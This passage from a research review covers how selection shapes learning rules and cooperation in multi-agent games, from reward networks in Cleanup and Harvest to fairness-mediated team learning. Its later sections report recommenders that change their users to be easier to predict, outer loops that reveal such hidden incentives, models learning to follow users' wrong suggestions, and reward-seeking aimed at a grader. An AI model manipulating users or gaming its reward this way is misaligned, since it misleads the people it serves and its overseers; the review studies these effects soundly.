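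In Harvest, both output weights became large, with opposite signs. A made-up example shows what this allows. Let $S$ be a weighted sum of everyone's recent apples, and let

$$u = \max(0, S) - 2\max(0, S - 10).$$

The internal reward rises to 10 as $S$ rises to 10, then falls, reaching 5 at $S = 15$. An agent with this reward function benefits when the group eats at a moderate rate but not when it strips the field. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the more complex function discouraged overharvesting.

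The first-layer weights were positive but otherwise arbitrary. The other four players were drawn at random in each episode, so there was little selection pressure to treat the second player's number differently from the fifth's.

### Why random matching selects against altruism

A public goods game shows why the matching and the fitness measure matter. In the version used in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each of $n$ players has one point and either keeps it or contributes it. The game multiplies the contributions by $k$ and divides the result equally among all players, including those who kept their point.

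With five players and $k = 2$, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A contributed point returns 0.4 to every player, so contributing it lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.6 and raises the other four players' combined payoff by 1.6.

Under random matching, contributors and free-riders meet the same mix of partners. If a fraction $p$ of the population contributes, a contributor earns $0.4 + 1.6p$ on average and a free-rider earns $1 + 1.6p$. The free-rider earns 0.6 more whatever $p$ is, so selection on individual return removes contributors, even though a population of contributors would earn twice as much per agent as a population of free-riders. Copying successful agents doesn't change this, because a free-rider is about as likely to meet a contributor's copies as the contributor is.

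Assortment gives contributors better partners. Let $r$ be the difference between the probability that a contributor's partner contributes and the probability that a free-rider's partner does. The advantage of contributing is then

$$-\Big(1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big) + r\,\frac{(n-1)k}{n} = -0.6 + 1.6\,r,$$

which is positive when $r$ exceeds 0.375. This is a form of Hamilton's rule from biology, according to which altruism spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost.

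Group fitness, where the outer loop scores each player on the group's total, reverses the selection against contributors even without assortment, because a contribution raises that total by $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$. The shared credit used to train DUOS has the same effect on the gradient.

The shared reward networks of Wang and colleagues combine group fitness with complete assortment. All five players use the same network, so $r = 1$, and a network that makes them contribute gives each a return of 2 instead of 1. Selection would therefore favor that network even if it used the return of one randomly chosen player, which on average is a fifth of the group's total. Using the total makes the score less noisy, but on this calculation sharing alone is enough for selection to favor cooperation. Wang and colleagues did not test sharing and group fitness separately.

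### Discovered or supplied

In both successful conditions, the selection scheme itself favored cooperation. With shared networks, fitness was the group's return. With assortative matching, the researchers defined a measure of cooperativeness and the program used it to match agents, which few real settings would allow. The measure used in Harvest is also crude, because it counts an agent that is merely bad at picking apples as cooperative.

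Only the condition with random matching and individual networks tested whether altruism could evolve without such help, and in Cleanup it did not evolve. The modest gain in Harvest may not require altruism, because an agent can also protect its own future supply by picking more slowly or by tagging others to deter them. Agents in this condition tagged each other more often than agents with retrospective shared networks.

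Evolution produced a way to turn a slow group-level score into a reward that an agent can learn from at every step. This is an achievement, since nobody specified that Harvest would need a more complex motive than Cleanup. But it doesn't show that the resulting motives would survive among agents with different ones. In the public goods game, a free-rider who joined four contributors would earn 2.6 while each contributor earned 1.6. The reward networks evolved without this kind of competition, because rival networks never met in the same episode.

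Selection on individual return doesn't always produce defection, despite the failure under random matching. The M-FOS agents showed this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each faced a single partner for a whole lifetime, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents met new groups in each episode. Wang and colleagues list recognising others across episodes as a future extension. The next section covers formal models, including some in which fairness evolves.

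### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Willis and colleagues tested selection on individual payoff in a population of 512 simulated users of AI assistants. Each user chose one of three language models and a selfish or collective attitude. Users then played 20-round games in random groups, using programs their chosen model had written to play with that attitude. Afterward, they tended to imitate others who had earned more. The table shows the average outcome over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. A welfare of 100% is the highest possible total payoff.

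| Game | Collective attitude, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective attitude, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contributing to avert a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The public goods calculation predicts part of this pattern. With $k = 2$, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.5 in a group of four and by 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since some small groups consist entirely of collective strategies by chance. Chance grouping alone can't explain the better results if strategies always contribute or never do, because the average loss from contributing is the same however the players are grouped. But many of the collective strategies cooperate only when enough others do, so they can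 do well together and limit their losses in other groups.

Weak selection may also have helped. Even with the largest possible difference in payoff, a user copied the more successful user only 73% of the time, and random changes of attitude pushed the population towards an even split. The results depended on the strength of selection, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports the opposite outcome. In its simulation, language-model agents with different moral types competed to survive, and selfish agents did badly in every setting, partly because they sometimes killed each other pre-emptively. The agents could form beliefs about one another, whereas Willis and colleagues' agents were anonymous and saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round.

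Other studies build relatedness or group fitness into the design. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave each agent a fixed string of genes and rewarded it for its own payoff plus its partner's payoff times the share of genes they had in common. In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate when this share exceeded the ratio of cost to benefit, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added reward, all of them defected. The researchers supplied the preference for relatives, so the result shows that simple learners can act on it but not that it would evolve.

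In *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), all members of a group share a controller and a mutation operator, and selection acts on the group's net resource intake and how long its members survive. As in Gallego's searches, a group gains nothing directly when one member takes resources from another.

But group selection doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) describes models in which, without spatial structure, selection works against cooperation among both individuals and groups. Assortment can also arise without a central matchmaker. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses how learners' rules for choosing partners change the rewards they face, and finds that the learning rate strongly affects whether clusters of cooperators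 form.

Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent knows the others' rewards exactly. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) removed this assumption in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, although they set the social preferences by hand instead of evolving them. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same model to the others' observations and actions. It estimates their rewards as what it would have earned in their place, which is accurate when all agents value the same things.

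In Cleanup and in a game where some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can escape, the best of these agents did as well as agents that saw the true rewards. When they had a preference against inequality in Cleanup, they produced more and left the worst-off agent with more than twice as much. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but nearly all the extra apples went to one agent. In the lever game, the same agents always pulled the lever until Mohamed and colleagues gave every agent a running record of everyone's estimated rewards across episodes. An agent that had been ahead then gained less from further rewards, and the agents began to share the job of pulling the lever.

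## Mathematical models of evolving learning rules

Evolutionary game theorists have studied how selection acts on learning rules in games small enough to analyse or simulate many thousands of times. Their models contain no neural networks, but they can often show why one rule replaces another, which is hard to work out from a population of agents playing Cleanup.

### Two timescales

The models have two levels, which correspond to the inner and outer loops. In the short run, each player keeps one learning rule and uses it to adjust its strategy to a partner. In the long run, rules spread or disappear according to the payoffs earned by the players who use them, either because successful players have more offspring or because other players copy their rules.

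Suppose the population contains two rules, F and S. Let $a_{FS}$ be the average payoff of a learner with rule F whose partner uses rule S, and define $a_{FF}$, $a_{SF}$ and $a_{SS}$ in the same way. If a fraction $x$ of the population uses F and partners meet at random, the two rules earn

$$f_F = x\,a_{FF} + (1-x)\,a_{FS}, \qquad f_S = x\,a_{SF} + (1-x)\,a_{SS}.$$

The replicator equation, $dx/dt = x(1-x)(f_F - f_S)$, then makes F spread whenever its learners earn more on average.

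In an early analysis, Harley concluded that a learning rule can be evolutionarily stable only if it learns the game's evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* objects that Harley treated the other learners as a fixed, averaged environment. A naive learner treats other learners the same way.

### Fairness-mediated team learning

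*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares two learning rules that differ only in the learner's objective. Both players start with random memory-one strategies of five probabilities. At each learning step, one player tries changing one of its probabilities by up to 0.1 and keeps the change if it serves its objective against the partner's current strategy. Learning ends when neither player has accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

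A selfish learner accepts a change if it raises the learner's own payoff. This makes it a naive learner that uses trial and error instead of gradients.

The alternative is fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL), which has two objectives. For efficiency, the learner accepts changes that raise the two players' total payoff. For fairness, it accepts changes that bring their payoffs closer together. If the current payoffs are $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Y$, it chooses efficiency with probability

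$$\omega = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\pi_X-\pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

and fairness otherwise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the learner always chooses efficiency when the payoffs are equal, 61% of the time when they differ by 0.1, and about 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

The main test was a donation game in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2, so each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Meulemans and colleagues used the same payoffs. From 100,000 random starting points, only about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When one of the two players used FMTL, almost all pairs cooperated.

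### How one learner leads the other out of defection

Two selfish learners who both start by always defecting never stop. If one of them uses FMTL instead, the pair escapes in a series of steps:

1. Both players earn 0, so there is no gap and the FMTL learner tries to raise the total. If it cooperates occasionally, it loses 1 each time but its partner gains 2, so it accepts the change.
2. The selfish learner has no reason to change yet. It goes on defecting and pulls ahead.
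3. The gap turns the FMTL learner towards fairness, and it accepts changes that reduce its partner's lead, such as cooperating less often after a defection.
4. When the gap has narrowed, it tries to raise the total again. By switching between the two objectives, it eventually arrives at a strategy that cooperates much more often after cooperation than after defection.
5. Once that difference exceeds about 50 percentage points, each act of cooperation brings the selfish learner back more than the 1 it costs. The selfish learner then increases its own payoff by cooperating more.

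Unlike LOLA, the FMTL learner can shape its partner without a model of how the partner learns, but it needs both of its objectives. When McAvoy and colleagues removed fairness, the learner tended to cooperate unconditionally and the selfish partner exploited it. Using only the fairness objective led to equal but low payoffs. Combining fairness with selfishness worked about as badly as pairing two selfish learners.

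### When selection removes selfish learners

To see which rule would spread, McAvoy and colleagues calculated the four payoffs after different numbers of learning steps in the donation game. If selection acts after fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning spreads, because the FMTL learner has made sacrifices and its partner has not yet responded. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is already common tends to spread. After about 60 steps, FMTL replaces selfish learning even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first. Selfish learning is therefore unstable only if learning rules change more slowly than strategies.

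FMTL spreads even though a selfish learner never earns less than its FMTL partner in any of the games. Suppose that every pair with an FMTL learner ends up cooperating and earns 1 each, while selfish pairs average about 0.06. Then $f_F = 1$ and $f_S = x + 0.06(1-x)$, so FMTL has an advantage of $0.94(1-x)$. This advantage is large when FMTL is rare, because most selfish learners then meet each other, and shrinks to almost nothing when FMTL is common, because nearly every selfish learner then has an FMTL partner that leads it to cooperate. If using FMTL lowered a learner's payoff by 0.05 a round, for instance because it had to track its partner's payoffs, about 5% of the population would stay selfish on these figures.

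The way fitness is measured also helps FMTL. Fitness depends only on how well a pair is doing after a given number of steps, so early sacrifices don't count. If fitness covered the whole lifetime, FMTL would need more than 60 steps to win.

The table extends the comparison to other games. The snowdrift game has the same order of payoffs as chicken. In the hero game, the players do best by choosing different actions but disagree about who should take which action. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome gives the pair a higher total payoff.

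| Game | Efficient outcomes, two selfish learners | Efficient outcomes, one FMTL learner | Can selfish learning survive in the long run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | Over 99% | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | Over 99% | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is worse than mutual defection | 3% | 20% | No |
| Stag hunt, two versions | 63% and 38% | 90% and 60% | No |
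| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | No |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | Over 99% | Over 99% | Yes |
| Hero game | Over 99% | Over 99% | Yes |

Selfish learning survives in the two games where selfish pairs already reach the highest total payoff. Those pairs often divide it unequally, with one player permanently in the better role, whereas pairs with an FMTL learner take turns. But a selfish learner is equally likely to get either role, so its average payoff is the same as if the players took turns, and selection does not favour the fairer rule.

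McAvoy and colleagues tuned $\sigma$ separately for each game, mostly to maximise FMTL's payoff against a selfish learner. This helped FMTL somewhat, but they report similar results with $\sigma = 0.25$ in all the main examples.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program but weren't told what their opponent was. The program was either extortionate or generous, and 16 students faced each of the two strongest versions. Against both versions, each cent a student added to the program's earnings added a third of a cent to the student's own, so a selfish learner should have come to cooperate equally often with either. Students cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds against either program. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program but only 33.3% with the extortionate one. Full cooperation with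 the extortionate program would have earned students about 19 cents a round and the program 37. The difference in cooperation disappeared in experiments where people knew they were playing a computer. Extortion may therefore work less well against people who think they are facing another person than against the naive learners used to train M-FOS.

### Selfish learners with different learning rates

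The 6% figure applies to isolated pairs of selfish learners. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners that all played one another and followed the gradient of their average payoff. Each strategy consisted of two probabilities of cooperating, one after the partner cooperated (reciprocity) and one after the partner defected (forgiveness).

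When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, it ended in generous tit-for-tat. This strategy almost always cooperates after the other player cooperates and, when the benefit of cooperation is twice its cost, also cooperates after about half of the other player's defections.

In both cases forgiveness collapsed first, because random strategies give a learner little reason to cooperate. The outcome then depended on how much reciprocity remained. Slow learners had barely changed their starting strategies, so some were still highly reciprocal when nobody forgave defections any more, and this made cooperation worthwhile for the rest. In a population with equal learning rates, no such highly reciprocal learners remained.

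Selfish learners can maintain cooperation without any social objective, provided they learn at different speeds. But Wolfe and Plotkin assigned the learning rates and kept them fixed. If successful agents passed on their rates, selection might remove the variation that made cooperation possible.

### Evolving the noise in learning

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, let selection act on a single number, a learner's payoff sensitivity $\beta$. Two players face the same game over and over, and each has a current action, C or D. At each step, one of them compares its payoff $\pi$ with the payoff $\pi'$ it would have earned from the other action, and switches with probability

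$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ the player tosses a coin. With a very large $\beta$ it switches whenever switching pays and almost never otherwise.

The payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, $-B$ for cooperating alone and $1-A$ for defecting alone. If both players have the same sensitivity, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD are

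$$\frac{1}{2+e^{A\beta}+e^{B\beta}}\,\big(e^{A\beta},\;1,\;1,\;e^{B\beta}\big).$$

Setting $A=-1$ and $B=1$ gives the earlier donation game. With $\beta=2$, the two exponentials are $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$ and $e^{2}\approx 7.39$, and the denominator is about 9.52. The players therefore spend 78% of the time in mutual defection, 1% in mutual cooperation, and 10.5% in each of the two outcomes where only one defects. Each earns about 0.12 a round, compared with 0.5 if both chose between the two actions with equal probability.

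Selection nevertheless favours higher sensitivity. In this game, defecting yields exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so a player cooperates a fraction $1/(1+e^{\beta})$ of the time regardless of its partner's sensitivity, which is 12% for $\beta=2$ and 0.7% for $\beta=5$. Among learners with $\beta=2$, a mutant with $\beta=5$ cooperates less but receives as much cooperation as the others, so its average payoff is 0.23 a round, compared with 0.12 for them. A more sensitive mutant has the same advantage at any $\beta$, so $\beta$ rises without limit while the average payoff falls towards zero.

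Most prisoner's dilemmas follow this pattern, except those in which defecting against a cooperator brings only a small gain. In these games, a partner switches to cooperation more readily when the learner cooperates, so a learner can benefit from being noisy enough to cooperate occasionally.

### Snowdrift games and stag hunts

In a snowdrift game, a noisy learner can gain from being hard to influence. In one example, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator earns 0.1.

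If a noisy player with $\beta = 2$ is cooperating alone against a sensitive player with $\beta = 16$, switching to defection would lower its payoff by only 0.1, so it switches 45% of the time when it gets the chance. Both players are then defecting, and if the sensitive player moves next, it switches to cooperation with probability 83%. The noisy player now earns 1.5. Switching back would lower its payoff by 0.5, so it does that only 27% of the time. The roles therefore change in the noisy player's favour more often than against it.

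Some sensitivity is still useful, because two very noisy players spend much of their time outside either equilibrium. Starting from $\beta=0$, evolution in this example raised the sensitivity to about 5.58, where neither a noisier nor a more sensitive mutant could invade. Couto and colleagues found such a finite sensitivity in every snowdrift game where the temptation to defect on a cooperator exceeds the gain from giving in to a defector, and in some others. LOLA gained a similar advantage over M-FOS in chicken, but by committing first rather than through noise.

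The population can split in stag hunts where hunting hare is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Two sensitive learners mostly hunt hare in these games because hunting stag alone is risky. A noisy learner sometimes hunts stag anyway, and a sensitive partner quickly joins in. This pair hunts stag together more often than two sensitive learners do, and the sensitive partner's quick reactions help avoid mismatches. In one example, sensitivity rose to about 3.01 before the population split into learners who acted almost at random and learners who nearly always chose the best reply. Average payoffs eventually increased. When hunting stag is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to do either, the population does not split, and ever-higher sensitivity benefits everyone.

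Couto and colleagues tried four other learning rules, including two forms of reinforcement learning. The details varied considerably, but for each rule they found games in which selection stopped at a finite sensitivity.

### Why the two models disagree

In the donation game, McAvoy and colleagues found that selection favours a rule that produces cooperation, whereas Couto and colleagues' model leads to almost universal defection. In both models, a rule's success depends only on its learners' own payoffs, so the fitness measure doesn't explain the difference.

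The outcomes differed mainly because selection had different learning rules to choose from. One population included a rule with social objectives. In the other, the rules differed only in how noisy they were, so a learner could respond more or less strongly to its own payoff but could not take its partner's payoff into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could therefore improve only by defecting more reliably.

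The strategies also differ, as McAvoy and colleagues used strategies for a repeated game, which can reward a partner for cooperating. In the main model of Couto and colleagues, a player can only choose C or D. FMTL would probably fail there too. Its learner would cooperate to raise the total payoff, see its partner pull ahead, defect to close the payoff gap, and repeat this cycle without giving the selfish partner a reason to cooperate. When Couto and colleagues briefly examined learners who choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, rising, finite and splitting sensitivities were all possible, depending on how strongly the players discounted the future.

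### Evolved social rewards

Selection can also act on what a learner finds rewarding, as it did on the reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest. *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2017) models pairs of reinforcement learners that play a prisoner's dilemma together for 150 rounds. Each learner inherits four internal rewards, one for each outcome, and learns from these, but its number of offspring depends on the real payoffs. A pair can settle permanently on an outcome only if both players find it rewarding.

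Conditionally cooperative and selfish learners both did well. Conditionally cooperative learners found mutual cooperation rewarding and cooperating alone punishing, so they cooperated with each other but learned to defect against defectors. Selfish learners found only their own defection rewarding, and the simulations spent about 15 to 20% of the time with them at every ratio of benefit to cost. In games of only 10 rounds, selfish learners were the most common type because the others learned to defect against them too slowly. In the simplified analysis with four types of reward, purely other-regarding learners, who enjoyed cooperating even with a defector, lost to every other type in direct competition and survived only in certain mixtures.

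The evolved rewards often differed from the real payoffs. When all four rewards could evolve freely, mutual defection had the highest reward on average, though its real payoff was only the third highest. A learner that finds mutual defection rewarding settles on it quickly against a selfish partner and so avoids exploitation. Dridi and Akçay also simulated rewards calculated from both players' payoffs. Concern for the partner evolved when the benefit of cooperation was high enough. One player then more often cooperated while the other defected, but mutual cooperation did not become more common.

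Pairs formed at random and selection acted on individual payoffs, as in the Cleanup runs where altruism failed to evolve. Here, however, each learner kept the same partner for the whole game.

### Few rules, small games and known payoffs

The results of these models depend on which rules they include. FMTL replaced selfish learning in a population that contained only those two rules. A rule trained to exploit FMTL might do better than either, but the models did not include one. The simulations of the student experiment suggest that FMTL would at least resist plain extortion, since an FMTL learner did not cooperate fully with the extortionate program, while a selfish learner did. An outer loop that searches a large space of rules, as in the search for DUOS, can find strategies that no modeller thought to include.

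Most of the games have two players and two actions. Couto and colleagues found the same three patterns of evolution in public goods games with three players. They expect noise to help less in larger groups, where one player's behaviour affects the others less.

The models also assume that players know a lot about payoffs. An FMTL learner doesn't need exact figures, but it has to judge whether a change would raise the pair's total payoff or narrow the gap between their payoffs, and both depend on what the partner earns. Agents in larger games can sometimes estimate the partner's payoff, as Mohamed and colleagues' agents did.

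*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds that concern for others can evolve in a wide range of two-player games, but it assumes perfect information. Dridi and Akçay summarise earlier work as showing that such preferences can be stable if players can observe each other's preferences before acting, and that otherwise selection leads back to preferences that match the player's own fitness. Repeated play can partly make up for not observing a partner's preferences, because the partner's behaviour gradually reveals them.

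*Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* points out that when strategies spread by imitation, individuals must be able to tell which strategies earn more. This common assumption is less of a problem for computer searches, because the program measures each learner's payoff in an outer loop. A better rule can therefore spread without the learners knowing how well the others are doing.

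## Incentives that appear only when an outer loop is added

McAvoy and colleagues' model showed that the timing of an outer loop's measurements can determine what it selects for. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied a related effect in single learners. A learner may ignore a way of raising its score because the benefit arrives only after the current update. An outer loop that measures later results can select learners that use this method, even though nobody has changed the scoring rule.

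### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues' main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. But the recommender's designers wanted better predictions, and an accuracy score doesn't show which route raised it.

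Four terms describe how an incentive relates to a learner:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. The recommender has an incentive to drive some users away if they are harder to predict than the rest.
- It is hidden if the learner would not come to behave that way more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and experience. This can happen if training never connects a recommendation to its effect on who returns.
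- It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour, given enough capacity and experience.
- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another incentive is stronger.

A learner that doesn't pursue an incentive may just be too weak to do so. To rule this out, Krueger and colleagues built two environments simple enough that a learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed. A learner passes these "unit tests" by ignoring the delayed benefit.

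### A worse prediction that makes the next target easier

In the supervised-learning test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of 0, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for both is 0. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 on the next step.

Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts 0 has an average total error of $1 + 1 = 2$. If it always predicts just over 0.5 for the second number, its average error on that number rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first number is zero from the next step on, so the total falls to about 1.25.

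Ordinary gradient descent does not exploit this opportunity, because the gradient of the current error always pulls the second prediction back towards 0 and does not account for the effect on later targets. Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, which copies strong learners over weak ones. They scored each learner on its error at the last step before selection, when a learner that has kept its second prediction above 0.5 already has the easier target. With large populations, PBT often produced learners that failed the test.

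### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays each round against its own previous action. The table gives its reward.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 a round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The inner loop uses REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the goal is an agent that cares only about the present and so has no reason to manipulate its own future inputs.

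An agent that cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ earns on average

$$p - \frac{p}{2} - \frac12 = \frac{p-1}{2}.$$

The first $p$ comes from having cooperated in the previous round. The inner loop treats the previous action as fixed, so only the $-p/2$ term affects its update, and it lowers $p$. PBT compares the rewards of whole agents, and an agent with $p = 0.7$ earns −0.15 on average, while one with $p = 0.3$ earns −0.35.

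Without an outer loop, agents almost never failed. With PBT they often did, but only when the population was large enough and selection was frequent enough. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent for PBT to copy, and more frequent selection gives PBT more chances to counteract the inner loop, which pushes agents towards defection.

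PBT produced some cooperation even when it selected after every step, so that its horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also benefits from a correlation between an agent's successive actions, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is now collecting the reward for it.

They illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so PBT copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, because the last action in its environment was cooperation, but the original defector earns −0.5. If we continue the calculation with the same payoffs, both defectors earn −0.5 in the round after that. PBT then starts replacing them with copies of the cooperators, and three rounds later everyone is cooperating again.

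In control experiments, REINFORCE replaced PBT as the outer loop and maximised the total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, even without PBT.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action, again with a discount factor of 0. The agent usually repeated its last action, so its experience of each action came mostly after that same action. In 10 of 30 runs, it kept cooperating most of the time. To get this result, Krueger and colleagues had to make the initial state cooperative and give the agent one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Still, the experiment shows that a hidden incentive can also appear without an outer loop.

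### Users who drift in a simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more interested in the kind of article at the top, and more or less likely to visit again depending on how much that article interested them.

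The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. PBT trained 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the service. Every ten steps, it copied the weights of the most accurate ones over those of the least accurate, but it tuned no hyperparameters. Over 20 trials, PBT raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, the service had usually lost all but one type of user.

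Users in the simulation drift whatever the recommender does, so the relevant result is the extra drift under PBT. Some of this extra drift could accompany better predictions, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with less drift than ordinary training when accuracy was below about 60%, and with more drift when it was higher, which suggests that only fairly accurate recommenders could benefit from changing their users. The pattern held for other settings as long as the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The simulation is far too crude to indicate how large the effect would be on a real platform.

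### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, in which $N$ learners train in $N$ copies of the environment and change places in a fixed rotation at every step. If $N$ is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection step.

In the prisoner's dilemma test, a learner that cooperates still gives up 0.5, but the extra point goes to whichever learner comes next. If the others cooperate with average probability $q$, the learner earns

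$$q - \frac{p}{2} - \frac12,$$

which falls as its own $p$ rises. Cooperation now helps a rival in the same population, and selection works against it for the same reason that it removes contributors from a randomly matched public goods game.

Swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well for small populations with very short intervals between selection steps. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

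In the recommender experiment, context swapping made no clear difference to the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the news service gradually acquire different users, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience suddenly has to make predictions for another. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where every copy always has the same rules and the same best action. Context swapping therefore needs environments that stay similar, which is hard to arrange when the learners it is meant to control change their environments.

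### Other learners as part of the future input

A partner's future policy is part of an agent's future input, so steering a partner's learning is a kind of auto-induced distributional shift. This suggests that selection over whole lifetimes can favour opponent shaping even if no single update optimises for it, though Krueger and colleagues did not test agents whose partners were learning. A naive learner's gradient hides the incentive because it treats the partner as fixed, but a fitness score that includes the partner's later behaviour can reveal it.

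The unit tests alone give this inference limited support. PBT copies an agent's weights as well as its learning rate, so it can select a cooperative policy directly, and the REINFORCE outer loop also adjusted the policy. An outer loop that changes only the update rule has less control, because it has to find a rule that leads agents to learn the behaviour. DUOS is better evidence because its search changed only the rule.

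The effect of the selection interval probably doesn't carry over either. In the unit tests, the benefit arrives one step later, so even frequent selection captures it, but training a partner can take dozens of updates.

A multi-agent counterpart to context swapping is to change each agent's partner after every update. No agent would then profit from training a partner, so an outer loop should no longer favour agents that extort slow learners. Swapping partners would also remove one reason the outer loop favours agents that reward a partner's cooperation in later matches.

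### How traits spread in ordinary training

Several studies from late 2026 examine what selection favours inside ordinary reinforcement learning. They concern a single model whose behaviour changes in response to reward, with no outer loop over learning rules, so they apply to meta-learning only by analogy.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a language model's possible answers as a population. An update makes some answers more likely and others less likely. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The average level $T$ of the trait then changes by

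$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s].$$

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Its second term measures how the trait score of a given answer changes, and is zero if the trait depends only on the prompt and the answer. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update makes these 10% more likely and the rest 10% less likely. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.05$, so the share that agrees rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if agreement is not part of the reward, as long as the answers that the update makes more likely tend to agree with the user.

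Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The questions came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After training, they tested whether the model followed wrong suggestions. When suggestions had been right at least half the time, five of nine runs ended with the model following almost every wrong one. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there had been none, suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so the model learned to follow suggestions only when doing so helped it earn reward.

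The sum of the covariances matched the measured change to within 0.016. Because the equation is an identity, this agreement mainly confirms that Soubki and colleagues sampled enough answers. Calculating $\omega$ requires the model after the update, so the equation can account for changes only after they happen. In principle, the same accounting could apply to an outer loop, with update rules as the population and a tendency to shape partners as the trait, but Soubki and colleagues did not try this.

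*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) addresses the causes of such changes with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that. If the same computation is spread over 100 environments instead of 10, a skill useful in only one environment gets a tenth as much practice, while a strategy that works everywhere gets as much as before.

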